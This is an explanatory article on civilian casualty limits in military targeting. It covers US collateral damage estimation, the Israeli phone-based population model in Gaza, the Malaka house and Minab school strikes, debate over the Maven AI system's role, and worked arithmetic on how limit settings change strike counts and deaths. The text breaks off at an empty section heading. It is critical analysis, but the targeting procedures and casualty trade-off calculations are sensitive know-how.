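# Adjustable limits on civilian casualties in military targeting systems, and who sets them

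## What is a civilian casualty limit, and what does it decide?

A civilian casualty limit is a number that a military command sets before its forces begin to strike. If planners expect a strike to kill more civilians than that number, the officer who would ordinarily approve the strike must cancel it, change it or ask a superior. The United States military called its limit the non-combatant cut-off value, or NCV, and removed the term from its doctrine in 2018. The Israeli military reportedly calls its limit the collateral damage degree.

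The law of war allows some attacks that will kill civilians but sets no maximum number of deaths, so somebody has to judge each case. Adams, a United States Air Force lawyer writing in 2017, put the number of separate Islamic State targets at over 23,000, far more than a president or defence secretary could review one by one. Under a casualty limit, commanders close to the fighting decide on strikes expected to kill few or no civilians and refer the rest to their superiors. Setting a limit also makes people discuss civilian deaths before a campaign starts. Sarah Holewinski, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told Defense Daily that without some such number "you don't have the forcing mechanism to have that conversation".

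Applying the limit means comparing it with the civilian estimate, the predicted number of civilian casualties from one strike. Specialists produce the estimate through collateral damage estimation (CDE), which is based on the weapon's effects, the buildings nearby and the people likely to be in them. The limit comes from the rules of engagement, the orders governing when, where and against whom a military may use force. A commander can therefore raise or lower the limit without changing how analysts make the estimate.

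*No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, defines the casualty estimate as covering both civilians and "noncombatants", a group that includes military medics, chaplains, prisoners and wounded enemy fighters. The estimate includes injuries as well as deaths, but public discussion of limits is mostly about people killed.

### The path of a planned strike

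Suppose intelligence officers find a house in a town where an armed group keeps rockets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American doctrine for what should happen next, a cycle of six phases. It begins when the commander of the whole operation issues objectives, priorities and guidance. The staffs of the air, land and sea forces then study possible targets and nominate those that would serve the objectives. Later phases match weapons to targets, assign forces, carry out the strike and assess the result. Intelligence agencies also vet each nominated target. The target's file must already contain some collateral damage considerations by then, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, so planners consider civilian harm well before anyone has a number for it.

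Next, somebody has to establish that the house is a rocket store, a step American forces call positive identification. The standard is "reasonable certainty" that the target is a legitimate military objective, according to people with military experience writing in Just Security, an online forum on national security law. If nobody can see the target, the rules of engagement may require two kinds of evidence, such as a telephone intercept plus earlier intelligence about a meeting in the building. If a drone crew following an enemy fighter loses sight of the person, it has to start the identification again. Planners also check the house against a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places.

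Planners estimate civilian harm and choose the weapon together, since each depends on the other. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, analysts draw the area in which a given bomb could hurt people or damage buildings, then look for civilian buildings and other civilian objects inside it. If they find none, the procedure supports the strike and nobody calculates a casualty figure. If a family lives next door to the target, planners try to shrink the danger area. They can delay the fuze so that the bomb bursts inside the target building or underground, choose an approach heading that throws fragments away from the neighbours, move the aimpoint to the side of the building farthest from them, or pick another weapon. Analysts predict a number of casualties only if civilians are still at risk after planners have tried these measures.

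Planners compare the estimate of four with the limit in force to determine who may approve the strike. The commander with that power is called the target engagement authority. In an example from Just Security, an estimate of two moves the decision from the team that normally handles targets to a one-star general. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a much bigger jump, in which the command must send any target whose estimate exceeds the NCV to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement delegate the decision to someone else. The two accounts are consistent if the rules of engagement require approval from more senior officers as the estimate rises. According to Just Security, the link between expected casualties and the power to approve strikes remained after the term NCV fell out of use.

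A military lawyer advises the commander throughout on the law of war and on how to interpret the rules of engagement, but the commander makes the decision. Adams reproduces the American checklist of five questions. The last question covers both whether the expected harm is excessive for the military gain and whether the decision has to go to the next level of command. The casualty limit settles only the second. The commander still has to weigh harm against gain, whatever the limit is.

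Many strikes go through a shorter version of this process. When troops are under fire, a pilot, a drone operator or a controller on the ground may make a quick "field" estimate. According to the Just Security article, most of the procedures it describes grew out of counter-insurgency, and many would be unworkable against an enemy of comparable strength.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or assesses targets for people who then approve or reject them. American analysts can make their estimates with or without an automated tool, and a course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) lists collateral damage software alongside a casualty worksheet. Once a system has an estimate of civilian casualties for every candidate target, the casualty limit can filter the whole list. The target yield is the number of candidates still available to strike after all limits are applied.

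Such a system may also have an identification cut-off, the minimum score at which it marks a person or building as a military target. This setting is easy to confuse with the casualty limit, but lowering the cut-off puts more people who may not be fighters on the target list, while raising the casualty limit allows strikes that endanger more bystanders.

### The two legal rules

The law that binds everyone in this chain appears in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

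The proportionality rule in article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries, damage to civilian property, or any combination of them, would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule therefore allows an attacker to hit a military target knowing that civilians will probably die, but not when the expected harm is too great for the military gain. Article 57 repeats the rule as a duty of those who plan or decide on an attack.

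Both halves of that comparison are estimates made before the attack. Schmitt and Widmar (2014), in *On Target*, stress that lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a violation. By the same logic, an attack that kills nobody by luck can still have been unlawful. Schmitt and Widmar adopt a test under which harm is excessive when there is "a significant imbalance" between it and the advantage, and they reject the idea that the rule calls for strict arithmetic.

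The precautions rule, in article 57, contains several duties:

- Take constant care to spare civilians.
- Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.
- Choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it.
- Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.
- Call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.
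- Give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.

What counts as "feasible" depends partly on military needs. Schmitt and Widmar give the example of a drone with excellent sensors that a commander needs elsewhere on the battlefield. The attacker may then use a soldier with binoculars instead.

An attack has to satisfy both rules. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), attackers must have taken all feasible precautions and must not have expected excessive harm. The Just Security article argues that the precautions rule protects civilians better in practice, because proportionality compares two things that are each hard to measure and have no common scale.

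Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol, but Schmitt and Widmar report that both accept nearly all its targeting provisions as customary law. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty, and it includes the proportionality rule. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law. In a reply that the journalist Charlie Savage published in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, the Pentagon described its procedures for reducing civilian casualties as "often much more restrictive" than the law requires.

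### Three readings of one number

If the limit is 10 and two proposed strikes have estimates of 4 and 14 civilian casualties, what happens to each proposal depends on how one interprets the limit.

In American doctrine, a civilian casualty limit determines when the decision to strike must go to a superior. The officer on duty may decide about the strike with an estimate of 4 casualties, but a superior must decide about the strike with an estimate of 14. Either may approve or reject the strike. Under the strictest limit, zero, a single expected casualty sends the decision to the President or the Secretary of Defense. Adams writes that even then, targets with a possible casualty are not all off-limits.

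Under the precautions rule, a limit of 10 does not give an attacker permission to kill up to ten civilians. If it is feasible to use a smaller bomb that would destroy the same rockets and lower the estimate from 4 to 0, the attacker has to use it, even though 4 is already below the limit. But a busy headquarters could still come to treat the limit as permission, because an estimate of 4 involves no call to a superior, no delay and no second opinion.

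Strikes expected to exceed a limit of 10 civilian casualties need higher approval, and this can come close to a ban because approval from the top may take days when a crew has minutes. Adams imagines an American bomber over Haditha, in Iraq, that has hit an Islamic State weapons store and destroyed about a third of it. One fighter lies wounded nearby. Under American definitions, he is now a noncombatant, so a second bomb needs the Secretary of Defense's approval. The crew cannot get it in time and flies home, and other fighters carry off the weapons. Adams tells the story to argue that wounded fighters should not count, but it also shows a general problem, which is that referring the decision upward often rules out a strike on any target that will soon be gone.

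Governments sometimes do intend a limit as a ban. According to the Just Security article, the United States has at times set thresholds above which forces may not attack, whatever the military advantage, at least without high-level approval. From 2013, the Obama administration required "near certainty" that counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities would kill or injure no civilians.

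The limit of 10 does not settle whether a strike is lawful, because the proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the limit contains no information about advantage. Schmitt and Widmar discuss night attacks on Taliban leaders asleep at home, perhaps with their families. They write that some leaders are not important enough to justify any significant loss of civilian life, but that for others the balance may favour the attack even though civilians will die. Four expected deaths could therefore be excessive for one target, while fourteen might not be for another. Lawyers dispute whether a command can address this by setting separate limits for more and less valuable targets.

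### Per strike, per class of target, per day

A limit must specify what it applies to as well as a number. The American NCV applied to each strike on a target, and its value varied from one conflict to another. A per-strike limit does not cap total civilian deaths. With a limit of 10, a command could carry out 50 strikes in a day, each expected to kill 9 civilians, for an expected total of 450, without any officer having to ask a superior for approval.

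A command can instead set limits by class of target, for example 0 for an ordinary fighter, 5 for the leader of a small unit and 20 for a senior commander. This takes rough account of military advantage, but it also makes the decision depend heavily on how the target is classified. A strike expected to cause 14 civilian casualties would exceed the limit for an ordinary fighter, but it would fall within the limit if an analyst reclassified the same person as a senior commander.

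A daily limit caps the total estimated civilian casualties from all strikes in a day. If the limit is 100 and each strike has an estimate of 9, strikes have to stop after the eleventh, when the total reaches 99. A single strike with an estimate of 100 would also fit within the limit. Commands can combine the three kinds of limit, and a strike then has to meet all of them. A reported limit of 20 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applied to every strike, to one class of target or to a whole day.

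## How does a military estimate the civilians a strike will kill?

To estimate civilian casualties, planners predict how far a weapon's blast and fragments will reach and how many people will be within that distance. Engineers can measure the reach by setting off weapons on a test range. The number of people is much harder to predict, because people move about and the planners are often far away. American analysts estimate it from standard tables of how many people occupy each kind of building. In Gaza, Israeli officers often relied on mobile phone activity.

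### The American method

The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction of 2015 builds collateral damage estimation on five questions. In plain terms they are:

1. Has somebody positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or environmental hazards within reach of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
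5. Is that harm excessive for the military gain, and does a more senior commander have to decide?

The Joint Chiefs reworded the first question in 2015 to reflect that identifying the target is not mainly the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst therefore starts from someone else's identification, and any mistake in it carries into the rest of the calculation.

Analysts work through up to five levels and stop as soon as they find that no civilians are at risk. At Level 1 they search for civilian objects within a generous distance of the target. At Level 2 they repeat the search using distances for precision-guided weapons in general. At Level 3 they look at particular weapons and fuzes, and at Level 4 they refine the result with details such as how nearby buildings would shield the people inside. At Level 5 they estimate the casualties. The distances come from reference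 tables that list a "collateral effects radius" for each weapon. A joint technical group of the armed services produces the tables and approves any software that estimates shielding. According to the instruction, common tools that only trace lines of sight may not reproduce a weapon's effects accurately.

For Level 5, the analyst needs three figures for each building at risk. One is the floor area that the weapon would affect. Another is the population density for that kind of building at the time of the attack. The third is a casualty factor, a fraction that allows for the people in the area who would escape unhurt. The instruction has separate casualty factors for precision-guided weapons, unguided air-dropped weapons and ballistic weapons fired from the surface. Regional commands set priorities for the density tables with Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre,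 and the Joint Staff oversees the tables so that analysts everywhere use the same ones. In its simplest form the sum is:

casualties = affected area × people per unit of area × casualty factor

In the earlier example, an armed group keeps rockets in a house next door to a family. With invented numbers, suppose the bomb would affect 200 of the 400 square metres of floor space in the family's building. The table gives four people per 100 square metres at night, and the casualty factor is 0.5, so the estimate for a night attack is 2 × 4 × 0.5, or four casualties. In the daytime, when most of the family is out, the density falls to one person per 100 square metres and the estimate falls to one casualty. Planners could therefore reduce the estimate by waiting until morning. If the neighbouring building were a school, the estimate would be lower at night.

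The figure of four is an average for buildings of that type. If the family has taken in relatives from a bombed district, and three times the usual number of people are asleep there, the expected casualties rise to 12, but an analyst who has only the table will still estimate four.

Some targets need extra steps. For a large site with both military and civilian uses, such as a factory, the 2015 instruction added a way to work out what percentage of the site a strike would affect, so analysts do not have to count everyone who works there. If a strike could break a dam, the Naval Oceanographic Office supplies casualty estimates for Level 5. The method does not cover secondary explosions, which are a serious risk at a house full of rockets, and it assumes that the bomb works properly and lands where the crew aimed it.

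Two computer programs automated parts of this work. DCiDE led the analyst through the levels and drew the danger area on an image of the target. The Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, or DIEE, let analysts estimate damage, fix the target's coordinates and choose a weapon in one program, where they had previously used separate ones. The programs made estimates faster and more uniform but gave analysts no new information about who was in the building, so an estimate from DIEE could be as wrong as one from a paper worksheet.

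### Counting phones in Gaza

Density tables describe a town in ordinary times, so they are of little use once most people have fled. Israeli officers faced this problem in northern Gaza in late 2023. Their solution is publicly known mainly through a New York Times investigation by Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Seventeen of them said intelligence officers routinely used a simple model based on phones.

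The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It estimated the number of working phones in each sector from the signals that reached mobile phone towers. By comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels, it then estimated what proportion of the sector's residents had stayed. To get a figure for one building, officers typically assumed that its residents had left at the same rate as everyone else in the sector. As a formula:

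people in the building = pre-war residents × (phone activity now ÷ phone activity before the war)

In a hypothetical case where 20 people had lived in a building and the sector's phone activity had fallen to a quarter of its former level, the formula would multiply 20 by one quarter to give an estimate of five people.

Officers had better methods. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to nearby conversations, and in some cases they could tell which floor the person was on. They also tried to trace the phones of everyone known to have lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. In earlier campaigns, the military had commonly kept a specific building under extensive surveillance. But seven officials and soldiers said the military was now pursuing so many targets that officers often had no time for any of this, particularly when the target was a low-ranking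 fighter early in the war.

In the phone model, a phone with no electricity or no network looked the same as a phone whose owner had left. Power and networks often failed in Gaza, and these outages always lowered the estimate. Tower signals also locate a phone only roughly, so some phones that appeared to be in one neighbourhood were in the next, which could raise or lower an estimate.

Three officers said the estimates can also be wrong because people gather in large groups in wartime. In a sector of ten houses, each with ten residents before the war, phone activity might fall to a fifth of its old level. The formula would correctly estimate that 20 people remain and assign two to each house. If all 20 had moved into one house, the total would be right but the count for every house would be wrong. The overestimates for the nine empty houses would not offset the underestimate for the tenth,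 where a strike could kill 20 civilians when the officer expected two.

The estimates also went out of date. Eight officers told Kingsley that hours often passed between the assessment and the strike. In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer connected to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas. Intelligence officers had last checked where he was and who was with him seven hours earlier. He had since left, and the strike killed two women. A better way of counting phones would not have prevented those deaths, because the count would still have been seven hours old.

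### The Malaka house

On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit the extended Malaka family's three-storey house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was trying to destroy a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen members of the family had lived in the house before the war, but relatives had since joined them, and 52 people were crowded into the bottom two floors at the time of the strike. Two brothers who survived, Hazem and Nidal Malaka, drew a family tree for the reporters with the names of the people inside. By their count at least 42 died, including Hazem's pregnant wife, his son and his daughter.

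The military has not disclosed its estimate for the strike, but Kingsley worked out roughly what the phone model would have produced. Because most people had left the surrounding neighbourhood, Zeitoun, the model would have given an estimate of only a handful of civilians in the house. If, for example, a fifth of the sector's phone activity remained, the estimate would have been 16 × 0.2, or about three people.

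More accurate phone data would have helped very little. Even if nobody had left Zeitoun, the formula would have given 16, less than a third of the true number. It starts with the number of people who used to live in a building and adjusts for those who have left, but it does not account for people who have moved in. This was a basic flaw in a territory where hundreds of thousands of people had been told to leave their homes. An estimate of three would pass a casualty limit of 10, even though the real number was more than five times that limit.

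Phone reception then failed across Gaza several hours before the strike. Any reading officers took during the outage would have made Zeitoun look even emptier. An officer using the more careful method, searching for the phones of the 16 pre-war residents, might have found no signal and concluded that nobody was home. With the network working, that search could have found those residents, but it would still have missed relatives whose phones weren't linked to the address.

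This reconstruction shows what the model would have estimated, but nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether officers relied on the model alone that day. The death toll comes from the family. Hazem Malaka said the authorities had not recorded most of the victims, because hospitals register deaths and the bodies were still under the rubble.

### Warnings, and the argument over error rates

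American and Israeli officers both noticed the problem during the bombing. Two senior American military officials told Kingsley that, starting in November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command, which runs the most secret American commando units, repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were disastrously inaccurate. Throughout November and December, Israeli Air Force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians before a strike. According to internal military assessments, little or nothing happened in response for at least several weeks. The air force was also supposed to recheck the estimates of civilian presence but did not always do so.

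The Israeli military did not answer the newspaper's questions about the model. It said in general terms that its methods, including its use of digital technology, "adhere to the rules of law".

To measure a model's accuracy, analysts have to compare its estimates with the actual casualties from many strikes. A single strike shows little, because even a good model will sometimes be wrong. In another invented example, a command carries out 100 strikes with an average estimate of two casualties each, and investigators later find 600 casualties in total. The estimates were too low by a factor of three, and analysts could correct the next ones. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets in Gaza said that the military rarely tried to count the civilian dead, even when it reviewed completed strikes, which made it almost impossible to judge the model's accuracy.

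The Pentagon has maintained that compiling error statistics for its casualty-estimation software would be impractical. Critics of that position include Larry Lewis, who has studied civilian casualties in American operations; Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist; and Chris Woods, who founded the monitoring group Airwars.

The Pentagon is right that it is difficult to compare estimates with actual casualties. Investigators often cannot reach the site of a strike, and they may be unable to tell which of the dead were fighters. American estimates cover injuries as well as deaths, while public counts often cover only deaths. A crew may also change the weapon or the aimpoint at the last minute, so the estimate on file no longer describes the attack. The Malaka case suggests that the count may be least complete where the estimate was least accurate, because a collapsed building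 full of people leaves few witnesses and many unrecovered bodies.

But these are reasons to give wide margins of error, not to omit them. Airwars, which is outside the military, already publishes casualty figures for individual strikes. A command has its own estimates and video, and the exact time and place of each bomb, so it could at least check a sample of those estimates. Until it does, an officer who receives an estimate of four cannot know whether the true number is likely to be between three and five or between zero and 40.

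### A school recorded as a military site

Besides misjudging how many civilians are in or near a target, a military can get its estimate wrong by recording a civilian target as something else.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during morning classes. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a strongly partisan article that collects reporting from larger outlets, gives the local prosecutor's final count as 156 dead, including 120 pupils. Other counts run to 175 or more. The article describes the weapons as two American Tomahawk cruise missiles. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) referred more cautiously to "at least one U.S. missile".

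The school had once been part of a neighboring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but a wall had separated the two for about ten years before the strike. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, took the target's coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database, according to a preliminary inquiry that The New York Times reported in March. The entry was out of date and still showed the school as part of the compound.

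A casualty limit does not protect against an error like this one. If planners believe a building is part of a military base, they will assume the people inside are military and look for civilians only in the surrounding area. The estimate could then be zero, which would satisfy even the strictest limit. The estimate for Minab is not public, so it is not known whether this is exactly what happened. But the population tables would have helped only if somebody had first entered the building as a school. The strike came at about 10:45 a.m., when a table for schools would have shown a high density.

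The no-strike list should have protected the school in Minab. The Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction requires a division of the Defense Intelligence Agency to maintain data on protected sites, including educational ones, and requires regional commands to keep their no-strike lists in a central store, the Modernized Integrated Database. If an old entry is wrong, both the target file and the no-strike list may therefore be wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the military missed a note identifying the Minab site as a school and that the agency was late in moving to a newer database.

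US officials have acknowledged American involvement only gradually. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In March an unnamed US official said a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), and the military opened a formal investigation. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. By June Trump was saying that "mistakes are made" and that nobody had done it on purpose, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026).

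The most detailed official findings so far come from the United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran. In September 2026 it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible, as the precautions rule requires, to verify that the school was a military objective. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its view that the failure went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". This wording supports the claim that American forces aimed at that building and were reckless about what it was. Anzalone, writing for an anti-war website, goes further and summarises it as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted the school. American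 officials did not reply to the mission's requests for information, and the State Department has said that it does not consider the report credible.

The Pentagon's own report was still secret in mid-October 2026, so everything publicly known about its contents comes from leaks. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that advisers to the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, had told staff that the report would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

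### What part AI played at Minab

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Maven is a decision-support system that combines data from many sources. The officials' account describes the campaign as a whole and does not establish that Maven selected the school, or that anyone consulted it about that building. When reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role in the strike, Central Command declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

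The claim that AI contributed to this strike rests on officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises their account, in which outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. The headline makes a stronger claim than the summary, which lists AI as only one of four causes. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Kalinin, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, names Maven as the system involved.

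Other sources blame people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Such mistakes happened before Maven had a central role in choosing targets.

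These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. If the database entry was years out of date, software did not create the original error, but it could still have made the error more dangerous by turning old entries into a long list of targets faster than analysts could check them, or by giving officers the impression that somebody had already checked. "Overreliance on AI" could mean either, and the leaks do not make clear which, or whether Maven had newer evidence that the building was a school.

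According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are old, and they measure how well the software recognises objects, whereas the reported fault at Minab was a wrong label in a database. Even perfect image recognition would correct that fault only if somebody compared the label with a recent picture.

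That comparison was possible for the school, which the UN mission described as "clearly identifiable". According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope software will do such checks automatically by comparing each military target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person for review.

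## What happens when a setting in the software is changed?

Once every candidate target has a civilian estimate, software can compare the whole list with the casualty limit in one pass, and an officer who changes the limit gets a different list. The logic is a filter. A candidate stays on the list if it passes both of these tests:

- Its identification score is at or above the identification cut-off.
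- Its civilian estimate is at or below the casualty limit for its class of target.

A candidate that fails on identification never becomes a target, but one that fails only on the civilian estimate may still go to a superior, who can approve it. The invented examples below count only the strikes that officers could approve alone.

### Raising the limit on 100 targets

Suppose 100 candidates of the same class have passed the identification test. Analysts expect no civilian deaths at 40 of them. Another 25 have estimates of 1 to 5 deaths, averaging 3. Fifteen have estimates of 6 to 10, averaging 8, and 12 have estimates of 11 to 20, averaging 15. The last 8 have estimates above 20.

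| Casualty limit | Strikes allowed | Expected civilian deaths | Average deaths per strike | Deaths per target added since the previous limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| 5 | 65 | 75 | 1.2 | 3 |
| 10 | 80 | 195 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 20 | 92 | 375 | 4.1 | 15 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 20 adds 12 strikes (a 15 per cent increase) and 180 expected civilian deaths (a 92 per cent increase). Each added strike is expected to kill 15 civilians, but the average over all 92 strikes is about 4, because it includes 40 strikes that endanger no civilians. A commander who asks only for the average before approving the change will get a reassuringly low number that mostly reflects strikes the old limit already allowed.

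The average number of expected deaths per strike can even fall while the total stays the same. If the list included another 100 targets with no civilians nearby, a limit of 20 would allow 192 strikes with the same 375 expected deaths, and the average would drop to about 2.

Each target that a higher limit newly allows has more estimated civilian deaths than any target allowed before. The number of newly allowed targets depends on the list. If no target had an estimate between 11 and 20, raising the limit from 10 to 20 would add none. A command that already has the estimates can work out this table for its own targets before it changes the limit.

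### The price that a limit implies

If every target is worth the same to a command, a casualty limit acts like a price. Let each target be worth 1, and let *p* be the fraction of a target that the command counts against each expected civilian death. A strike with a civilian estimate of *c* is then worth making when

1 − *p* × *c* ≥ 0, or *c* ≤ 1/*p*

A limit of N therefore corresponds to treating each civilian death as a loss equal to 1/N of the target's value. That is a tenth with a limit of 10 and a twentieth with a limit of 20, so doubling the limit halves the weight given to each death. No finite weight produces a limit of zero in every case, because a valuable enough target would always outweigh one death.

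The same holds for the list of 100 targets. If each death counts as one tenth of a target, a limit of 10 gives 80 targets minus 19.5 for the 195 deaths, a net value of 60.5. A limit of 5 gives 57.5 and a limit of 20 gives 54.5, so 10 is best. If each death counts as one twentieth of a target, the limit of 20 is best, with a net value of 73.25 compared with 70.25 for the limit of 10.

Commanders don't have to think in these terms, and the proportionality rule doesn't set a fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. The calculation is useful mainly for finding inconsistencies. For example, a command might set limits of 0 civilian deaths for an ordinary fighter, 5 for the leader of a small unit and 20 for a senior commander. If it applies the same ratio to every target, it must think a senior commander has about four times the military value of a unit leader, and an ordinary fighter less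 than a fifth of a unit leader's value. If its officers don't believe that, they are accepting civilian deaths to kill one type of target that they would not accept for the same military gain from another.

### Limits per strike and caps per day

A daily cap limits the total number of expected deaths but lets the number per strike vary. Suppose the command drops its per-strike limit and allows 195 expected deaths a day. If officers strike the targets with the lowest estimates first, they carry out the same 80 strikes that a per-strike limit of 10 would allow.

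The two rules give different results when the list of targets grows. With 200 targets in the same proportions, a limit of 10 per strike allows 160 strikes and 390 expected deaths. A cap of 195 total expected deaths allows roughly 135 strikes: all 80 targets with no civilians, all 50 of those averaging 3, and about five of those averaging 8. Under the cap, the command in effect becomes stricter about each target because it has more of them to choose from.

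This assumes that officers have the whole day's list in the morning. In practice targets turn up at all hours, and under a cap the order matters. If the 12 targets averaging 15 come up first, they use 180 of the 195. The remaining 15 cover five targets averaging 3. Adding the 40 targets with no civilians brings the day to 57 strikes instead of 80, for the same number of deaths. Under a per-strike limit, whether officers can strike a target with an estimate of 8 doesn't depend on when it appears, but under a cap it depends on what the command has already bombed that day.

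Faster software makes the difference between the two rules larger. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, says the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. With the limit still at 10, ten copies of the invented list would allow 800 strikes and 1,950 expected deaths, compared with 80 strikes and 195 expected deaths for one copy.

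But a longer target list doesn't necessarily put proportionally more civilians in danger. David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who led American air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. He expects the important ones to be invasion forces, transport links and buried command posts, many of them far from any civilians. Most casualty estimates on such a list would be zero, so the casualty limit would block very few strikes.

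### Lowering the identification cut-off

A command can also get more targets by accepting weaker evidence that each one is military. Israeli officers reportedly did this in Gaza with Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

Suppose that a lower cut-off adds another 100 people to the original list, with the same spread of civilian estimates, and that 30 of them are not fighters. With the limit still at 10, officers may approve 80 more strikes, which would kill an expected 195 more bystanders. If the mistakes are spread evenly, 24 of those strikes would be aimed at people who are not fighters. The civilian estimate includes only the people around the target, so it leaves out those 24, and the expected toll is 219. About 58 of the 195 bystanders would die in strikes on the wrong person, which bring no military gain.

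A command that wants 12 more strikes can therefore get them in two ways. It can raise the limit from 10 to 20, which adds 180 expected deaths. Or it can lower the cut-off until 15 more candidates appear, of which 12 would pass the limit. The estimates would then include only about 29 deaths. Adding the three or four people wrongly marked as fighters brings the total to about 33.

In this example, far fewer people die with the lower cut-off, but nearly a third of the new strikes would be on civilians whom the attackers had mistaken for fighters. A command that looked only at casualty estimates would still prefer the lower cut-off. But the precautions rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, no matter how few bystanders are nearby.

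### Why the strikes that pass are deadlier than expected

The deaths in these examples are estimates. Even when such estimates are right on average, the ones left after filtering out high estimates are too low on average.

A hypothetical list contains 100 houses, each with a target inside. Fifty of the houses hold 10 civilians each and 50 hold 30 each, and a strike would kill everyone in the house. Analysts mistake a fifth of the houses in each group for houses in the other. These errors cancel out across the list, so the average estimate is 20 civilians per house, the same as the true average.

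With a limit of 20, only houses with an estimate of 10 pass:

| | Houses | Civilians inside | Civilians expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really hold 10, estimated at 10 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
| Really hold 30, estimated at 10 | 10 | 300 | 100 |
| All houses that pass | 50 | 700 | 500 |

The strikes that pass the limit kill an average of 14 people each, though the analysts expected 10. Another ten houses have the opposite error, with 10 people in each and an estimate of 30. These overestimates made the estimates right on average, but the limit has removed those houses from the list. The errors no longer cancel out because an underestimate can get a strike approved, while an overestimate can only stop one. Statisticians call the general pattern regression to the mean, in which items picked for their low scores tend to have true values closer to the average.

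The size of the gap depends on how often analysts are wrong. If *e* is the share of houses they get wrong, the strikes that pass kill an average of 10 + 20*e* people. The average is 10 with perfect information and 18 if analysts get two houses in five wrong.

The error also depends on how crowded the area is. Suppose 80 of the houses hold 30 people and only 20 hold 10, and analysts still mistake a fifth of each kind for the other. They estimate 10 people for 32 houses, but half of those hold 30. Strikes on these houses would therefore hit an average of 20 people each, twice the estimate. In this version the estimates are also slightly low overall, averaging 23.6 people per house against a true 26. A method that worked fairly well in a half-empty district can therefore do much worse after families have moved in together, even if analysts make mistakes at the same rate.

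A command could test its method on all 100 houses in the first example and truthfully report that it had no bias. It would have to look at the houses it struck to find the problem. It could then correct its estimates by treating every 10 as 14. With a limit of 20, the same strikes would still be allowed, but the commander would know to expect 700 deaths instead of 500. With a limit of 12, the correction would stop all 50 strikes.

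The size of this effect in real campaigns is unknown because it depends on error rates that neither the United States nor Israel has published. The effect would add to any general tendency to underestimate, such as the one in the Gaza phone model.

### Arkin's ethical governor

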